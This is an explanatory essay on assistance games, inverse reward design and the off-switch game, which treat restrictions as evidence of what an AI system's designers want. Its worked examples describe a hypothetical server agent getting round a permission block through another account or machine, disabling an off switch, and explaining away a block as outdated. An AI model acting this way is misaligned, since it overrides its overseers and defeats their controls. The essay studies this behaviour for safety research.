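# Restrictions as evidence of what an AI system's designers want

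## The claim and the ideas behind it

The designers of an artificial agent usually give it an objective and limit what it may do to achieve it. These limits, or restrictions, include blocked actions, rules, permission boundaries and off switches. Researchers in AI safety have long worried that a capable agent would have reason to defeat its restrictions by breaking them, disabling them or going around them. One response is to build stronger restrictions. Another, which a group at the University of California, Berkeley, developed from 2016 onwards, is to change the objective. If the agent's task is to bring about whatever its designers want, and it is unsure what that is, then a restriction is evidence of what they want, because somebody probably had a reason for imposing it. The agent may therefore expect to do worse at its task if it overrides the restriction. Critics reply that this protects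 the designers only while the agent thinks it has more to learn about what they want.

### A blocked action

Suppose an agent maintains a company's servers. Its instructions are to finish each job as quickly as possible, and it scores outcomes in units of time saved. One job needs disk space, and wiping an old storage volume would save 10 units. The agent tries to wipe the volume, but someone has blocked that action for the agent's account, and no message explains why. The agent could get past the block, say by editing the permissions file or running the command from another account, but this would take some time and effort, which we call c.

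Suppose the agent is certain that speed is the whole objective. Respecting the block gains it nothing, and defeating the block gains it 10 − c, so it defeats the block whenever c is less than 10. If c is 3, it gains 7 units. If the attempt might fail, the agent compares expected utilities, which are the averages of each action's possible outcomes, weighted by probability. An attempt that uses up 3 units and works four times in five has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 3 = 5 units, which is still more than zero. The block affects the calculation only through the utility lost in trying to defeat it. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) observe in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that standard expected-utility theory requires the agent to get around an instruction when doing so has the higher utility.

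The best-known version of the argument concerns an off switch. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016) that a machine could resist being turned off without having an instinct for self-preservation. A robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee can't do so once it is switched off, so it has a strong incentive to disable its switch. Russell was answering researchers who had held that a machine would resist only if somebody programmed it with such an instinct.

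The designers of the server agent could raise c with a better lock or a penalty for tampering. That works if c exceeds 10 for every way of wiping the volume, and designers rarely know every way. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment, illustrates the problem with an imagined AI whose goal is human happiness. Its programmers penalize giving people heroin, so it turns to cocaine. They penalize all the known drugs, so it plans research into a new one. After more patches, it considers paying humans to administer the heroin. Each time, it picks the plan closest to the previous one that the penalties don't cover. The server agent could similarly leave the permissions file alone and move the volume's contents to a machine where it is allowed to delete them.

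This pattern arises only when the agent chooses actions for their consequences, the domain is too rich for anyone to list all the near substitutes for a banned action, and the objective omits part of what the programmers value. In tic-tac-toe, a ban on the centre square works because a programmer can check the other eight. One commenter on the Arbital entry accepts the reasoning but doubts that it matters much, because a design of the form "maximize this, except for that" looks so hopeless that reasonable people would work on something else. The server agent has exactly that form, since it is scored on speed and denied a permission. The commenter's objection is a fair reason one might want a different kind of objective.

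### Facts about the world and facts about the goal

Now suppose the agent's objective is whatever the designers want, and "finish quickly" was only their attempt to put that into words. The agent can no longer rely on the 10 units, because they measure only speed and it does not know what else the designers care about. The block now affects the agent's estimate of the benefit of wiping the volume as well as the downside, because the designers were more likely to prevent this action if it went against what they want.

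The block may teach the agent a fact about the world. For example, the volume may hold the only backup of the customer database, and whoever set the block knew that while the agent did not. An agent with a fixed goal can use this sort of information. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, note that even a robot that knows exactly what a human values may lack a key fact that the human has, and so may choose an action the human knows to be disastrous. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, similarly allows that an agent certain of its goal may still value human intervention because it catches the agent's mistakes. Clark reserves the word "settled" for an agent that sees no corrective value in intervention. The comparison of 10 with c therefore applies only to an agent that is sure of its goal and also thinks the block can teach it nothing about the disk.

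The proviso does little for the designers. An agent that maximizes speed values the backup only to the extent that losing it would slow the work down later. If restoring the database would fall to another team, the agent can learn for certain that this is the last copy and wipe it anyway. It can also list the contents of the volume, and if it finds no backup there, it is back to comparing 10 with c.

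The block may instead reveal a fact about the goal, which is that the designers care about something their instructions left out. Perhaps they want the old logs kept for an investigation, or want a person to approve every deletion. The agent could read every file on the volume without discovering this, because it is a fact about the designers. An agent certain that speed is the whole objective could use this fact to predict when the designers will interfere, but it would not change what it is trying to achieve. Only an agent that is unsure of its goal, and believes its goal is whatever the designers want, can treat the fact as a reason to stop.

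This difference matters for the problem of the nearest unblocked strategy. If the block is evidence that the designers want to keep the volume's contents, it is a reason to avoid every way of losing them, including through the other account or the other machine. It is also a weaker reason to avoid wiping similar volumes that nobody thought to protect. A forum post, *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, raises the same hope about patches in general, that an AI given enough examples might infer very different restrictions that nobody had written down, such as one against imprisoning small children. It also raises the worry that the AI would merely learn to manipulate the human.

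How much an agent can infer under the wider reading also depends on its model of the designers, that is, its assumption about how likely they are to write a given rule if they want a given thing. If the agent supposes that an administrator blocked its account by accident, or that the rule was written for a server the company has since retired, the workaround looks harmless again.

### Why uncertainty alone is not enough

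Doubt about the objective does not by itself make the agent careful. Suppose a sealed file that nobody will ever open contains the server agent's real objective, which is either speed or low power consumption, each with probability one half. Wiping the volume is worth 10 if the objective is speed and −4 if it is low power consumption. The agent takes the average, 3, and defeats the block whenever c is less than 3. It is unsure of its goal, but it behaves exactly like an agent that has a fixed goal and values the action at 3.

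In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell gives the general result that when uncertainty about the objective can never be resolved, the decision problem is equivalent to one with a definite, averaged objective. The equivalence fails once further evidence about the objective can arrive, but the source of that evidence matters. If someone is going to open the sealed file tomorrow and reveal the objective, the agent has a reason to wait. It still has no reason to care about the block, because the people who set it have no connection with what is in the file.

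The argument needs two more premises. The objective must be what the designers want, and the agent must believe that the designers' actions depend, at least roughly, on what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this by comparing a human who presses a robot's off switch with a bolt of lightning that stops it. Both end the task, but only the human's choice depends on whether the robot's plan was any good, so only the press is evidence about the plan. A robot that modelled the human as a source of random interruptions would gain nothing by leaving the switch in place.

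The tie to the designers can also go wrong if the agent adopts their desires as its own. A robot that watches people in the morning will infer that they want coffee, and a careless design might make the robot want coffee too. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) fixes this by giving the robot one constant objective, to obtain reward for the human. What the robot learns about coffee then changes how it pursues that objective. Likewise, the server agent always aims to serve the designers, even as its opinion about what would serve them changes.

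### From inverse reward design to assistance games

The true reward is the scoring of outcomes that the designers actually want, which they may be unable to write down. The proxy reward is the scoring they did write down as an approximation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses both terms this way. In the server case, the proxy is time saved, while the true reward might include backups, logs, privacy and much else. The agent starts with a prior, its probabilities for what the true reward might be, and updates it on evidence to get a posterior. If its prior gives zero probability to "the designers care about the logs", as it would if the agent were certain that only speed matters, its posterior will too, whatever the agent observes.

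The proxy reward, which is the reward function the designers actually wrote, is evidence of what they want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes Alice, an engineer who designs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it where there is only dirt and grass, and her reward function doesn't account for lava. If the robot meets lava and follows the reward literally, it may go straight across. But a reward function that penalized lava would have produced the same behaviour in every setting Alice considered, so the one she wrote is no evidence that she is indifferent to lava. Inverse reward design is the task of inferring the true reward from the proxy and the situations the designers wrote it for. The server agent can reason similarly about "as quickly as possible", which its designers may have written for jobs where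 nothing on the disk was worth keeping.

An assistance game models the human as a second player alongside the agent. Both act in the same world, see each other's actions, and receive the same reward. At the start, only the human knows the reward function. The agent has a prior over it, which the human also knows. Both gain when the human teaches and the agent learns, so neither behavior needs to be programmed in.

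The paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning gives an example in which a human and a robot make office supplies. The human can make two items, and the robot can then make either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Acting alone, the human would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that had no prior leaning and treated this as ordinary expert behaviour would conclude that staples matter more and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, giving up 0.02, the robot can infer that the two are worth nearly the same and make 50 of each, worth 50. Designers might likewise forbid slightly more than the current task requires, because the agent can learn from the ban about later tasks.

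Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state of the world and the agent's belief about the reward. A restriction that serves purely as evidence can therefore influence such an agent only by changing that belief. Whether the agent defers, meaning that it leaves a decision to the humans, also depends on the belief. This is the basis of the "fully updated deference" objection, which holds that an agent with nothing more to learn has no informational reason to defer.

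These ideas came together in 2016 and 2017, but they had older roots. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had warned in 1960 about machines that pursue a purpose other than the one their makers really desire, and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, dates from around 2000. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning followed in 2016. The paper on the off-switch game, which proves that under certain conditions an uncertain agent gains by leaving its off switch alone, circulated that year and appeared at a conference in 2017. Inverse reward design also dates from 2017. In *The AI must tolerate your safety measures*, a wiki entry last edited in February of that year, Yudkowsky set a similar aim as a design rule, that ideally the AI should positively want the safety measure to be there. Unlike the Berkeley papers, the entry does not offer a mechanism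 for achieving this.

Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) condensed the programme into three principles. The machine's only objective is to realize human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. "Assistance game" is now the usual name for the cooperative model. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended the third principle into a general method that covers corrections, spoken instructions, proxy rewards and switching the robot off. In each case the agent compares what the human did with what else they could have done. When a person presses the off switch, for example, the agent compares the robot behaviour that results with the behaviour that would have followed if the person had left the switch alone. The method also applies to a block on a server, since the designers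 could have allowed the action. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) still uses assistance games as a reference point for agents that act on someone's behalf.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that these models assume the human has a utility function and allow uncertainty only about which one. This is a serious problem when designers disagree with one another or have not made up their minds. But the server case requires only that the people who blocked the wipe prefer some outcomes to others, and that this preference contributed to the block.

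## Inferring what designers want from the rule they wrote

How much a restriction should change an agent's mind depends on how likely the agent thought harm was beforehand, and on how much more often designers restrict harmful actions than harmless ones. Suppose that wiping the storage volume gains the server agent 10 units of utility if the volume holds nothing of value, and loses 100 if it holds something the designers want to keep. (The effort c of getting past the block is small enough to ignore here.) The agent's prior probability of harm is 5%. Without the block, the expected utility of wiping is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 units, so the agent would wipe the volume.

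The agent now finds the block. It models the designers as installing such a block with probability 0.9 if the action is harmful and 0.1 if it is harmless. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, multiplies each possibility's prior by the probability it gives to what the agent has seen. The probability of harm and a block is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, and the probability of no harm and a block is 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. The posterior probability of harm is therefore 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or about 32%. Wiping is still probably harmless, but its expected utility is now 0.68 × 10 − 0.32 × 100, or about −25.

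### The break-even point

The block stops the agent if it is more than 1.9 times as likely when the action is harmful as when it is harmless. In the example it is nine times as likely. The threshold of 1.9 comes from comparing odds. If p is the probability of harm, the agent is indifferent when 10 × (1 − p) = 100 × p, which gives p = 1/11, or odds of 1 to 10. The prior odds were 1 to 19. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a block in the harmful case divided by its probability in the harmless case. Moving from 1 to 19 to 1 to 10 therefore takes a ratio of 19/10.

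In general, the threshold equals the gain divided by the loss, multiplied by the prior odds against harm, so it rises when the possible loss is smaller or the agent is more confident that the action is harmless. If the possible loss were 20 units instead of 100, the ratio would have to exceed 9.5, and the agent would bypass the same block. If the loss were 100 but the agent's prior probability of harm were one in a thousand, the ratio would have to be about 100. An agent that confident would respect the block only if its designers almost never blocked harmless actions.

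A block that the company applies everywhere by default gives the agent no information about whether wiping is harmful. The block is certain to be there in either case, so the ratio is 1, the posterior stays at 5%, and the agent wipes the volume. Now suppose the default is only partial: the company blocks wiping on nine machines in ten regardless of what they hold, and its administrators decide case by case on the rest with the probabilities above. The block is 99% likely in the harmful case and 91% likely in the harmless one, so the posterior for harm rises only to 5.4%, and the expected utility of wiping is still about 4. Companies often have good reasons to set permissions across the board, but an agent that treats restrictions purely as evidence will learn little from such settings about any particular action.

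If a block is evidence of what the designers want, so is the absence of one. Under the same model of the designers, an agent that finds wiping allowed should lower its probability of harm from 5% to 0.6%. This causes trouble when the agent is blocked from wiping the volume on one account but notices a second account from which it could. The block multiplies the odds of harm by nine, which raises the probability to 32%. If the agent treats the open second account as a separate decision to allow the wipe, it divides the odds by nine, returns to 5% and goes ahead. It has then switched to the nearest unblocked strategy, which the calculation was supposed to prevent. The agent's mistake is to assume that the designers made a decision about the second account. If they never thought of it, they were equally likely to leave it open whether or not the wipe was harmful, so the probability of harm stays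 at 32%.

### Inverse reward design

A formal version of the argument therefore has to represent what the designers had in mind, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do in inverse reward design. They start from the *reward design problem*, which they take from earlier work by Satinder Singh and others. A designer has a true reward, a setting in which she expects the agent to work, a set of proxy rewards she could write down, and a model of how the agent would behave in that setting under each proxy. She has to pick the proxy whose resulting behaviour scores best by the true reward. In the inverse problem, the agent has to infer the true reward from the setting, the available proxies, the behaviour each would produce, and the proxy she picked.

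The inference rests on one assumption, that a designer is likelier to pick a proxy the better the behaviour it produces in her setting, as judged by the true reward. Write t for a candidate true reward and s for the proxy she wrote. Let V(t, s) be the average score, by t, of the behaviour that s produces in her setting. The likelihood of the proxy is then

P(s | t) = exp(β × V(t, s)) / Z(t)

and the agent's posterior is its prior multiplied by this likelihood:

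P(t | s) ∝ P(t) × exp(β × V(t, s)) / Z(t)

The rationality parameter β is the agent's estimate of how good the designer is at choosing a proxy. At β = 0 she picks one at random, so her choice is not evidence of what she wants. When β is large, she almost always picks the best one. For a given β in between, each additional unit of a proxy's score multiplies the odds that she picks it by the same factor. This lets the agent learn from designers who make mistakes, though it assumes that bad mistakes are rarer than mild ones.

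The normalizing constant Z(t) is the sum of exp(β × V(t, s′)) over every proxy s′ the designer could have written. Dividing by it makes the probabilities of her possible choices sum to one. Some candidate true rewards give high scores to any behaviour, and without Z(t) the agent would favour them even though the designer's choice does nothing to support them. Dividing by Z(t) means that a candidate gains only if the chosen proxy scores well under it compared with the alternatives.

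Computing Z(t) exactly is usually infeasible. The sum runs over every reward function someone might have written, often infinitely many, and each term requires solving a planning problem to find out how the agent would behave under that proxy. Statisticians call such likelihoods doubly intractable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer two approximations. One sums over a limited sample of proxies. The other replaces the sum over possible proxies with a sum over possible behaviours. In this version, the agent works out how the proxy would have made it behave in the designer's setting, then applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if an expert had demonstrated that behaviour β times, with a larger β the more competent it thinks the designer is.

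In either version, the proxy tells the agent which behaviour was good in the designer's setting and nothing else. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, illustrate how much this leaves open with a flight-booking agent. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. Her first reward function counts only the price, and the agent picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, the agent picks a $7 nonstop flight, and she considers the job done. The next batch of flights includes a cheap overnight one, and the agent buys it. As with the lava, the reward function she wrote left her opinion of overnight flights unknown. (Mindermann and colleagues go on to have the agent ask her.)

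The same reasoning applies to the second account on the server. If the setting the designers had in mind did not include this account, a reward function that penalized using it would have produced the same behaviour in that setting as one that ignored it. V(t, s) is the same for both functions, so the designers' failure to penalize using the account is no evidence that they would allow it.

### The comparison with ordinary language

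Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to pragmatics, the study of how listeners get more from an utterance than its literal meaning. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red will usually conclude that some are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said "all". *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) sets out the standard mathematical model of this, called rational speech acts. The model has a literal listener who knows only what words mean, a speaker who chooses words for their effect on that listener, and a pragmatic listener who infers what the speaker meant from that choice.

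In their example, Alice announces that she ate some of the cookies. Suppose, for simplicity, that she is equally likely to have eaten half or all of them, and that she can say either "some" or "all". A literal listener who hears "some" thinks both cases equally likely, since "some" is true in both. A literal listener who hears "all" is certain that she ate them all. Now suppose Alice chooses each word in proportion to the probability that a literal listener who hears it would assign to the truth, which corresponds to a rationality parameter of 1. If she ate all the cookies, she says "all" two-thirds of the time and "some" one-third of the time. If she ate half, she always says "some". A pragmatic listener who hears "some" therefore puts the probability that cookies are left at 1 / (1 + 1/3), or three quarters.

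In inverse reward design, the designer is the speaker and the proxy reward is her utterance. An agent that maximizes the proxy is a literal listener, while one that asks why she chose this proxy over the others is a pragmatic listener. In standard models, the speaker wants the listener to have accurate beliefs. Sumers and colleagues instead assume a speaker who wants the listener to act well, which makes her words a proxy reward. This suits restrictions better, because an administrator who blocks an action mainly wants the agent not to do it and may not care whether it understands why. In an online experiment, their model predicted what people chose to say, and their pragmatic listener inferred the rewards those people were trying to convey. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) models a speaker who chooses words both to get the right action and to describe the reward.

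### Does the method cover restrictions?

A block on one action is a less complete statement of what somebody wants than a reward function. Reward-rational choice, the general method of Jeon and colleagues, makes up for much of this difference. It needs a choice set, which contains the options the person had, and a grounding function, which maps each option to the agent behaviour it leads to. The probability that the person chooses an option is then proportional to exp(β × the reward of that behaviour). Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form by supposing the agent knows only that a person's choices fall short of the best available by a certain amount on average. The exponential distribution is the one that fits this fact and assumes nothing further, and a larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β. If the person never errs, every choice becomes a hard constraint on the reward function,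 which must score the chosen behaviour at least as high as each alternative.

The paper's catalogue of human acts even includes the state of a room before the robot enters it, since an untrodden carpet suggests that people have been walking around it on purpose. The catalogue has no entry for restrictions. The closest is language, with the example "Do not go into the water". A robot could obey this literally by standing still, but a person who wanted that would have told the robot to stand still.

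The recipe still fits a block on the server, where the administrator can either block the wipe or allow it. Allowing it wipes the volume, which is worth 10 if harmless and −100 if harmful. Blocking it means the job is done the slow way, which is worth 0. With these values, the formula gives the probability of a block as 1 / (1 + exp(−100β)) in the harmful case and 1 / (1 + exp(10β)) in the harmless one. With the same 5% prior as before, the results are as follows.

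| β | Block if harmful | Block if harmless | Likelihood ratio | Posterior for harm | Expected utility of defeating the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1.0 | 5% | +4.5 |
| 0.02 | 88% | 45% | 2.0 | 9% | −0.3 |
| 0.05 | 99% | 38% | 2.6 | 12% | −3.4 |
| 0.2 | nearly 100% | 12% | 8.4 | 31% | −24 |

The values of β are small only because the stakes run to 100 units. A block gives the agent just enough reason to stop even when it comes from a rather careless administrator, who blocks nearly half of all harmless wipes. This is partly because an administrator who leaves a dangerous action open loses ten times as much as one who blocks a safe action, so the first mistake is much rarer in the model.

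This inference depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is about the choice set, the options the administrator was choosing among. Jeon and colleagues warn that the robot may get an implicit choice set wrong, since nobody tells it what the options were. If the administrator could only block wiping for every account in the company or for none, the block reflects the total damage all those accounts could do and is weak evidence about this volume. The company-wide default is an example.

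The second assumption is that the administrator expected the block to hold. If she thought the agent would go around it, blocking and allowing would both lead to a wiped volume. The two options would then have practically the same value, and her choice between them would be no evidence of what she wants. The calculation works only if she had in mind an agent that obeys blocks. That imagined agent corresponds to the literal listener, and the real agent has reason to behave like it only because she assumed such behavior when she chose.

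Under reward-rational choice, the kind of restriction the designers used is also evidence of what they want. A person who switches a robot off could have corrected it or spoken to it instead, and Jeon and colleagues call the choice between these options meta-choice. Similarly, a locked permission might indicate higher stakes than a written instruction would. An agent can also combine evidence from several restrictions. If the volume is blocked and a written rule also forbids deleting it, and each is nine times more likely in the harmful case, multiplying the ratios raises the probability of harm from 5% to 81%. This is valid only if the two restrictions are independent given what the designers want. If one script produced both, the second adds no evidence. Multiplying is also unsafe when the agent's model of the designers may be wrong. *Combining reward information from multiple sources*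 (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) proposes that an agent with conflicting evidence should fall back on a broader range of possible rewards.

A separate line of research works in the other direction, inferring constraints from a known reward and observed behavior. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the agent has a basic reward function and watches somebody act. Their algorithm repeatedly looks for the constraint that would best explain why the person did not do something more rewarding, and they tested it on recordings of people walking around an obstacle. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the approach to continuous, high-dimensional settings, and observes that most reward functions amount to "do this task while not doing these other things". The server agent, by contrast,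 has the constraint but lacks the reward that would explain it. The two inferences could complement each other, since an agent that sees people leave a volume alone for years has evidence for a rule that nobody wrote down.

### Uncertainty alone gives no caution

As the case of the sealed file showed, an agent that maximizes expected utility and cannot learn more takes no extra care just because it is unsure of the true reward. This holds however much is at stake. Suppose a robot can save 0.1 units of time by taking a shortcut across three squares of an unfamiliar hazard. Each square is worth +1 or −1, with equal probability, and the robot cannot find out which. The expected utility of the shortcut is 3 × (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1) + 0.1 = 0.1, so the robot crosses. It would also cross if the values were +1,000 and −1,000, as would a robot that was certain the hazard did not matter.

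To find a route's expected utility, the agent scores the route under each candidate reward and averages the scores, weighting each by the probability of that reward. It would get the same number if it first averaged the rewards with the same weights and then scored the route under that mean reward, so both methods rank the routes the same way.

The forum post *You know you have to maximise 0.5R1+0.5R2* states this result for two reward functions. A commenter replied that a real person in this position would run an experiment to find out which one was right. In another post, *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, the forum user michaelcohen (2023) suggests that people who hope uncertainty will make an agent cautious should put their hopes in expected information gain instead, which is how far the agent expects its beliefs to move as evidence comes in.

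Designers can also make an agent averse to uncertainty directly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognized that averaging would discard the uncertainty they had computed, so in their simulations the robot judged each route by the worst of a sample of plausible rewards. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a middle course between averaging and assuming the worst for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training language models on people's judgements. Its pessimistic "effective reward" is −k × log E[exp(−r/k)], where r is the uncertain reward, E is the average over its possible values, and k is an adjustable coefficient. The effective reward approaches the mean when k is very large and the worst case when k is close to zero. For a square with the hazard above, the mean is 0, the worst case is −1, and the effective reward at k = 1 is about −0.43.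 Somebody therefore has to choose how cautious the agent is, because uncertainty about the reward does not determine k.

The server argument still holds, because it doesn't require the agent to dislike uncertainty. The block stops the agent by moving the mean value of wiping from +4.5 to −25, and the agent then behaves exactly as if it were certain of that value. Uncertainty mattered only earlier, because an agent that gave harm a prior probability of zero would have kept a mean of +10 after seeing the block. The robot's choice also depends on the mean. If people fence off a hazard with probability 0.9 when it is bad and 0.1 when it is good, a fence raises the probability that the hazard is bad from 50% to 90%. The mean value of a square then falls to −0.8, so a shortcut that saves 0.1 is no longer worth taking.

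### Reasoning a rule away

An agent that interprets a reward function in light of the setting its designer wrote it for is more careful about things she left out, such as lava or overnight flights. It can also be less careful about things she included. In inverse reward design, the reward function she wrote affects the agent's posterior over what she wants only through the behaviour it produces in that setting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that two reward functions that produce similar behaviour there should therefore count as equally likely, whichever one she wrote.

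Suppose the server's designers add a heavy penalty for wiping any volume under a legal hold, but none of the volumes in their tests is under one. The reward function then behaves the same in the tests with or without the penalty. If an agent applies the method strictly, with the tests as its setting, the penalty gives it no evidence when it later meets a volume under a legal hold. Any human reader would object that the penalty is evidence, because nobody writes a clause about legal holds by accident. Precautions are typically rules for situations that designers hope will not come up, so many of them will have made no difference to anything the designers observed.

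The obvious fix is to let the setting include everything the designers were worried about, not just what they tested. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) do something close to this in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*. In their model, a speaker advises a listener who is picking mushrooms. The speaker cares about the current patch and H − 1 later patches that neither of them can see yet, where H is the speaker's horizon. When H is 1, the speaker says whatever gets the right mushroom picked now, including exaggerations such as calling a harmless feature valuable. When H is more than 2, speakers who can describe which features are good or bad always do so, because descriptions remain useful in later patches. This approach lets a rule about situations that have not yet arisen count as evidence of what the designers want.

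The listener then has to work out the speaker's horizon, or how far ahead the speaker was looking. In the simulations, a listener who took advice meant for one patch as advice for many overgeneralized, and did worse than one who took the words literally. A listener who inferred the horizon together with the rewards drew more conservative conclusions and avoided this loss. The simulations tested only overgeneralization. With safety rules, reading a rule too narrowly is more worrying, because a server agent that applies an old block too narrowly may lose 100 units, while one that applies it too broadly forgoes 10.

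Suppose the agent in the server example sees the block but suspects that it is left over from a server the company has since retired. If the agent is right, the block has no bearing on this volume, and the expected utility of wiping is still 4.5. If it is wrong, the expected utility is about −25. The agent therefore has to be about 85% confident that the block is out of date before it expects to gain by wiping the volume. At 90% confidence, it defeats the block and expects to gain about 1.5 units.

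An agent that treats a block only as evidence of what the administrator wants is not necessarily wrong to bypass it. Rules do outlive their purpose, and an administrator might be glad to see an outdated one ignored. But such a block restrains the agent only while the agent believes the reason for it still applies, and an agent that is good at explaining rules will often be able to find an explanation under which this one has lapsed. If the agent can easily ask the administrator, it has much less reason to act on its own explanation.

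## A proof that an uncertain agent leaves its off switch alone

The server agent has so far had two choices, to wipe the volume or leave it alone. Often it could also ask the administrator and wait for her answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this third choice in the off-switch game. They prove that an agent that is unsure what a human wants, and trusts her to know, expects to do best by leaving her able to stop it.

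### The game

A robot has a plan, and carrying it out would give a human utility U, which may be negative. She knows U, but she cannot write down her utility function for the robot. The robot has only a belief about U, meaning a probability for each value it might take, and its sole aim is to get her as much utility as possible. It moves first and has three options:

- It can act, which means carrying out the plan without giving her a chance to stop it. She gets U.
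- It can propose the plan and wait. If she lets it go ahead, she gets U. If she presses the off switch, she gets 0.
- It can switch itself off, in which case she gets 0.

Disabling the switch counts as acting, and so does anything else that takes the decision away from the human, such as finishing before she notices. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) stress in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that the model covers any situation in which an agent can leave a decision to a human, with or without a physical switch.

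The robot's incentive to wait, written Δ (delta), is the expected utility of waiting minus that of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here E is the average over the robot's belief about U, and π(U) is the probability that the human lets the plan go ahead when it is worth U to her. If Δ is positive, the robot expects to lose by disabling the switch.

### The proof

Theorem 1 of the paper assumes that the human is rational, meaning that she lets the plan go ahead if U is zero or more and presses the switch if U is negative.

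Let G be the probability that the plan would do good, multiplied by the average gain if it does. Let L be the probability that it would do harm, multiplied by the average size of the loss. Acting can bring either the gain or the loss, so its expected utility is G − L. Switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth G, because the human lets the plan go ahead if it would do good and stops it if it would do harm.

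If G is larger than L, the robot's better alternative is to act, and Δ = G − (G − L) = L. Otherwise its better alternative is to switch itself off, and Δ = G − 0 = G. Either way, Δ is the smaller of G and L. Neither can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot thinks the plan has some chance of doing good and some chance of doing harm, G and L are both positive, and waiting is strictly better than both alternatives.

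*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) works through an example of Russell's in which a robot assistant decides whether to book an expensive hotel. The robot thinks the booking is equally likely to have any value from −40 to 60 for its owner. She would like the hotel with a 60% chance and an average gain of 30, so G is 18. She would dislike it with a 40% chance and an average loss of 20, so L is 8. Booking at once is therefore worth 10, and asking her first is worth 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, the robot is 90% sure that she would like the hotel. Booking is then worth 40 and asking 40.5, so the robot still prefers to ask, but only slightly.

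The robot's belief matters only through the probability that the plan is good, the average gain and the average loss, as Wängberg and colleagues show for beliefs of any shape. (Two more numbers come in if the human can make mistakes.) A normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, is convenient because its mean and standard deviation separate how good the robot expects the plan to be from how unsure it is. With mean μ and standard deviation σ, waiting for a rational human is worth

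μ × Φ(μ/σ) + σ × φ(μ/σ)

where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ(z) is the area under it to the left of z. For a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, this is 1 × 0.691 + 2 × 0.352, or about 1.40. The table gives this case and four others.

| Mean of U | Standard deviation | Chance that the plan is harmful | Acting | Waiting | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2% | 1 | 1.004 | 0.004 |
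| 1 | 2 | 31% | 1 | 1.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 4 | 40% | 1 | 2.15 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 2 | 7% | 3 | 3.06 | 0.06 |
| −1 | 2 | 69% | −1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In the first two rows the robot expects the same benefit from the plan, but when it is four times as sure, its incentive to wait is more than ninety times smaller. The theorem guarantees that Δ is positive, but almost any inconvenience in waiting would outweigh a Δ of 0.004. In the last row, the robot has no reason to switch itself off either. It expects the plan to do harm, but it gains by proposing it because the human may know that the plan is one of the 31% that would do good.

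### A human and a bolt of lightning

The proof works only if the human's choice depends on U. Suppose the robot with mean 1 and standard deviation 2 has no human involved, and the only threat to its power is a storm, which strikes regardless of U. The robot can run on mains power, which the storm will cut off 31% of the time, or on a battery, which the storm can't affect. Staying on the mains is worth 0.69 × 1 = 0.69 and the battery is worth 1, so Δ is −0.31 and the robot takes the battery.

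A rational human would also stop this robot 31% of the time, but she would stop the harmful plans, so the plans she lets through are worth 2 on average. The plans that get through the storm are worth only 1 on average, the same as with no storm. More generally, if something lets the plan through with a fixed probability p whatever U is, leaving it in place is worth p × E[U]. This lies between 0 and E[U], so it can at best equal the better of acting and switching off.

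The same holds if the robot believes the human chooses at random. A robot that thinks people are right most of the time is an intermediate case, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove further results about how much human error it takes to remove the incentive.

### Free information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning "exactly analogous" to a theorem about the value of information, which is how much better an agent expects to do if it learns something before it acts. The theorem is usually credited to the statistician I. J. Good, who published a note on it in 1967. According to the theorem, an agent that maximizes expected utility never expects to do worse by making a free observation before it chooses.

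Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof. Suppose the agent must choose among several acts and can first run an experiment without losing anything by doing so. It could run the experiment, ignore the result and do the act that looked best beforehand, which would be worth exactly as much as doing that act at once. But after each possible result it can pick whichever act then looks best, and this cannot be worse than sticking to its first choice. Averaging over the results, the agent expects to do at least as well with the experiment as without it. It expects to do strictly better unless some single act would be best whatever the result.

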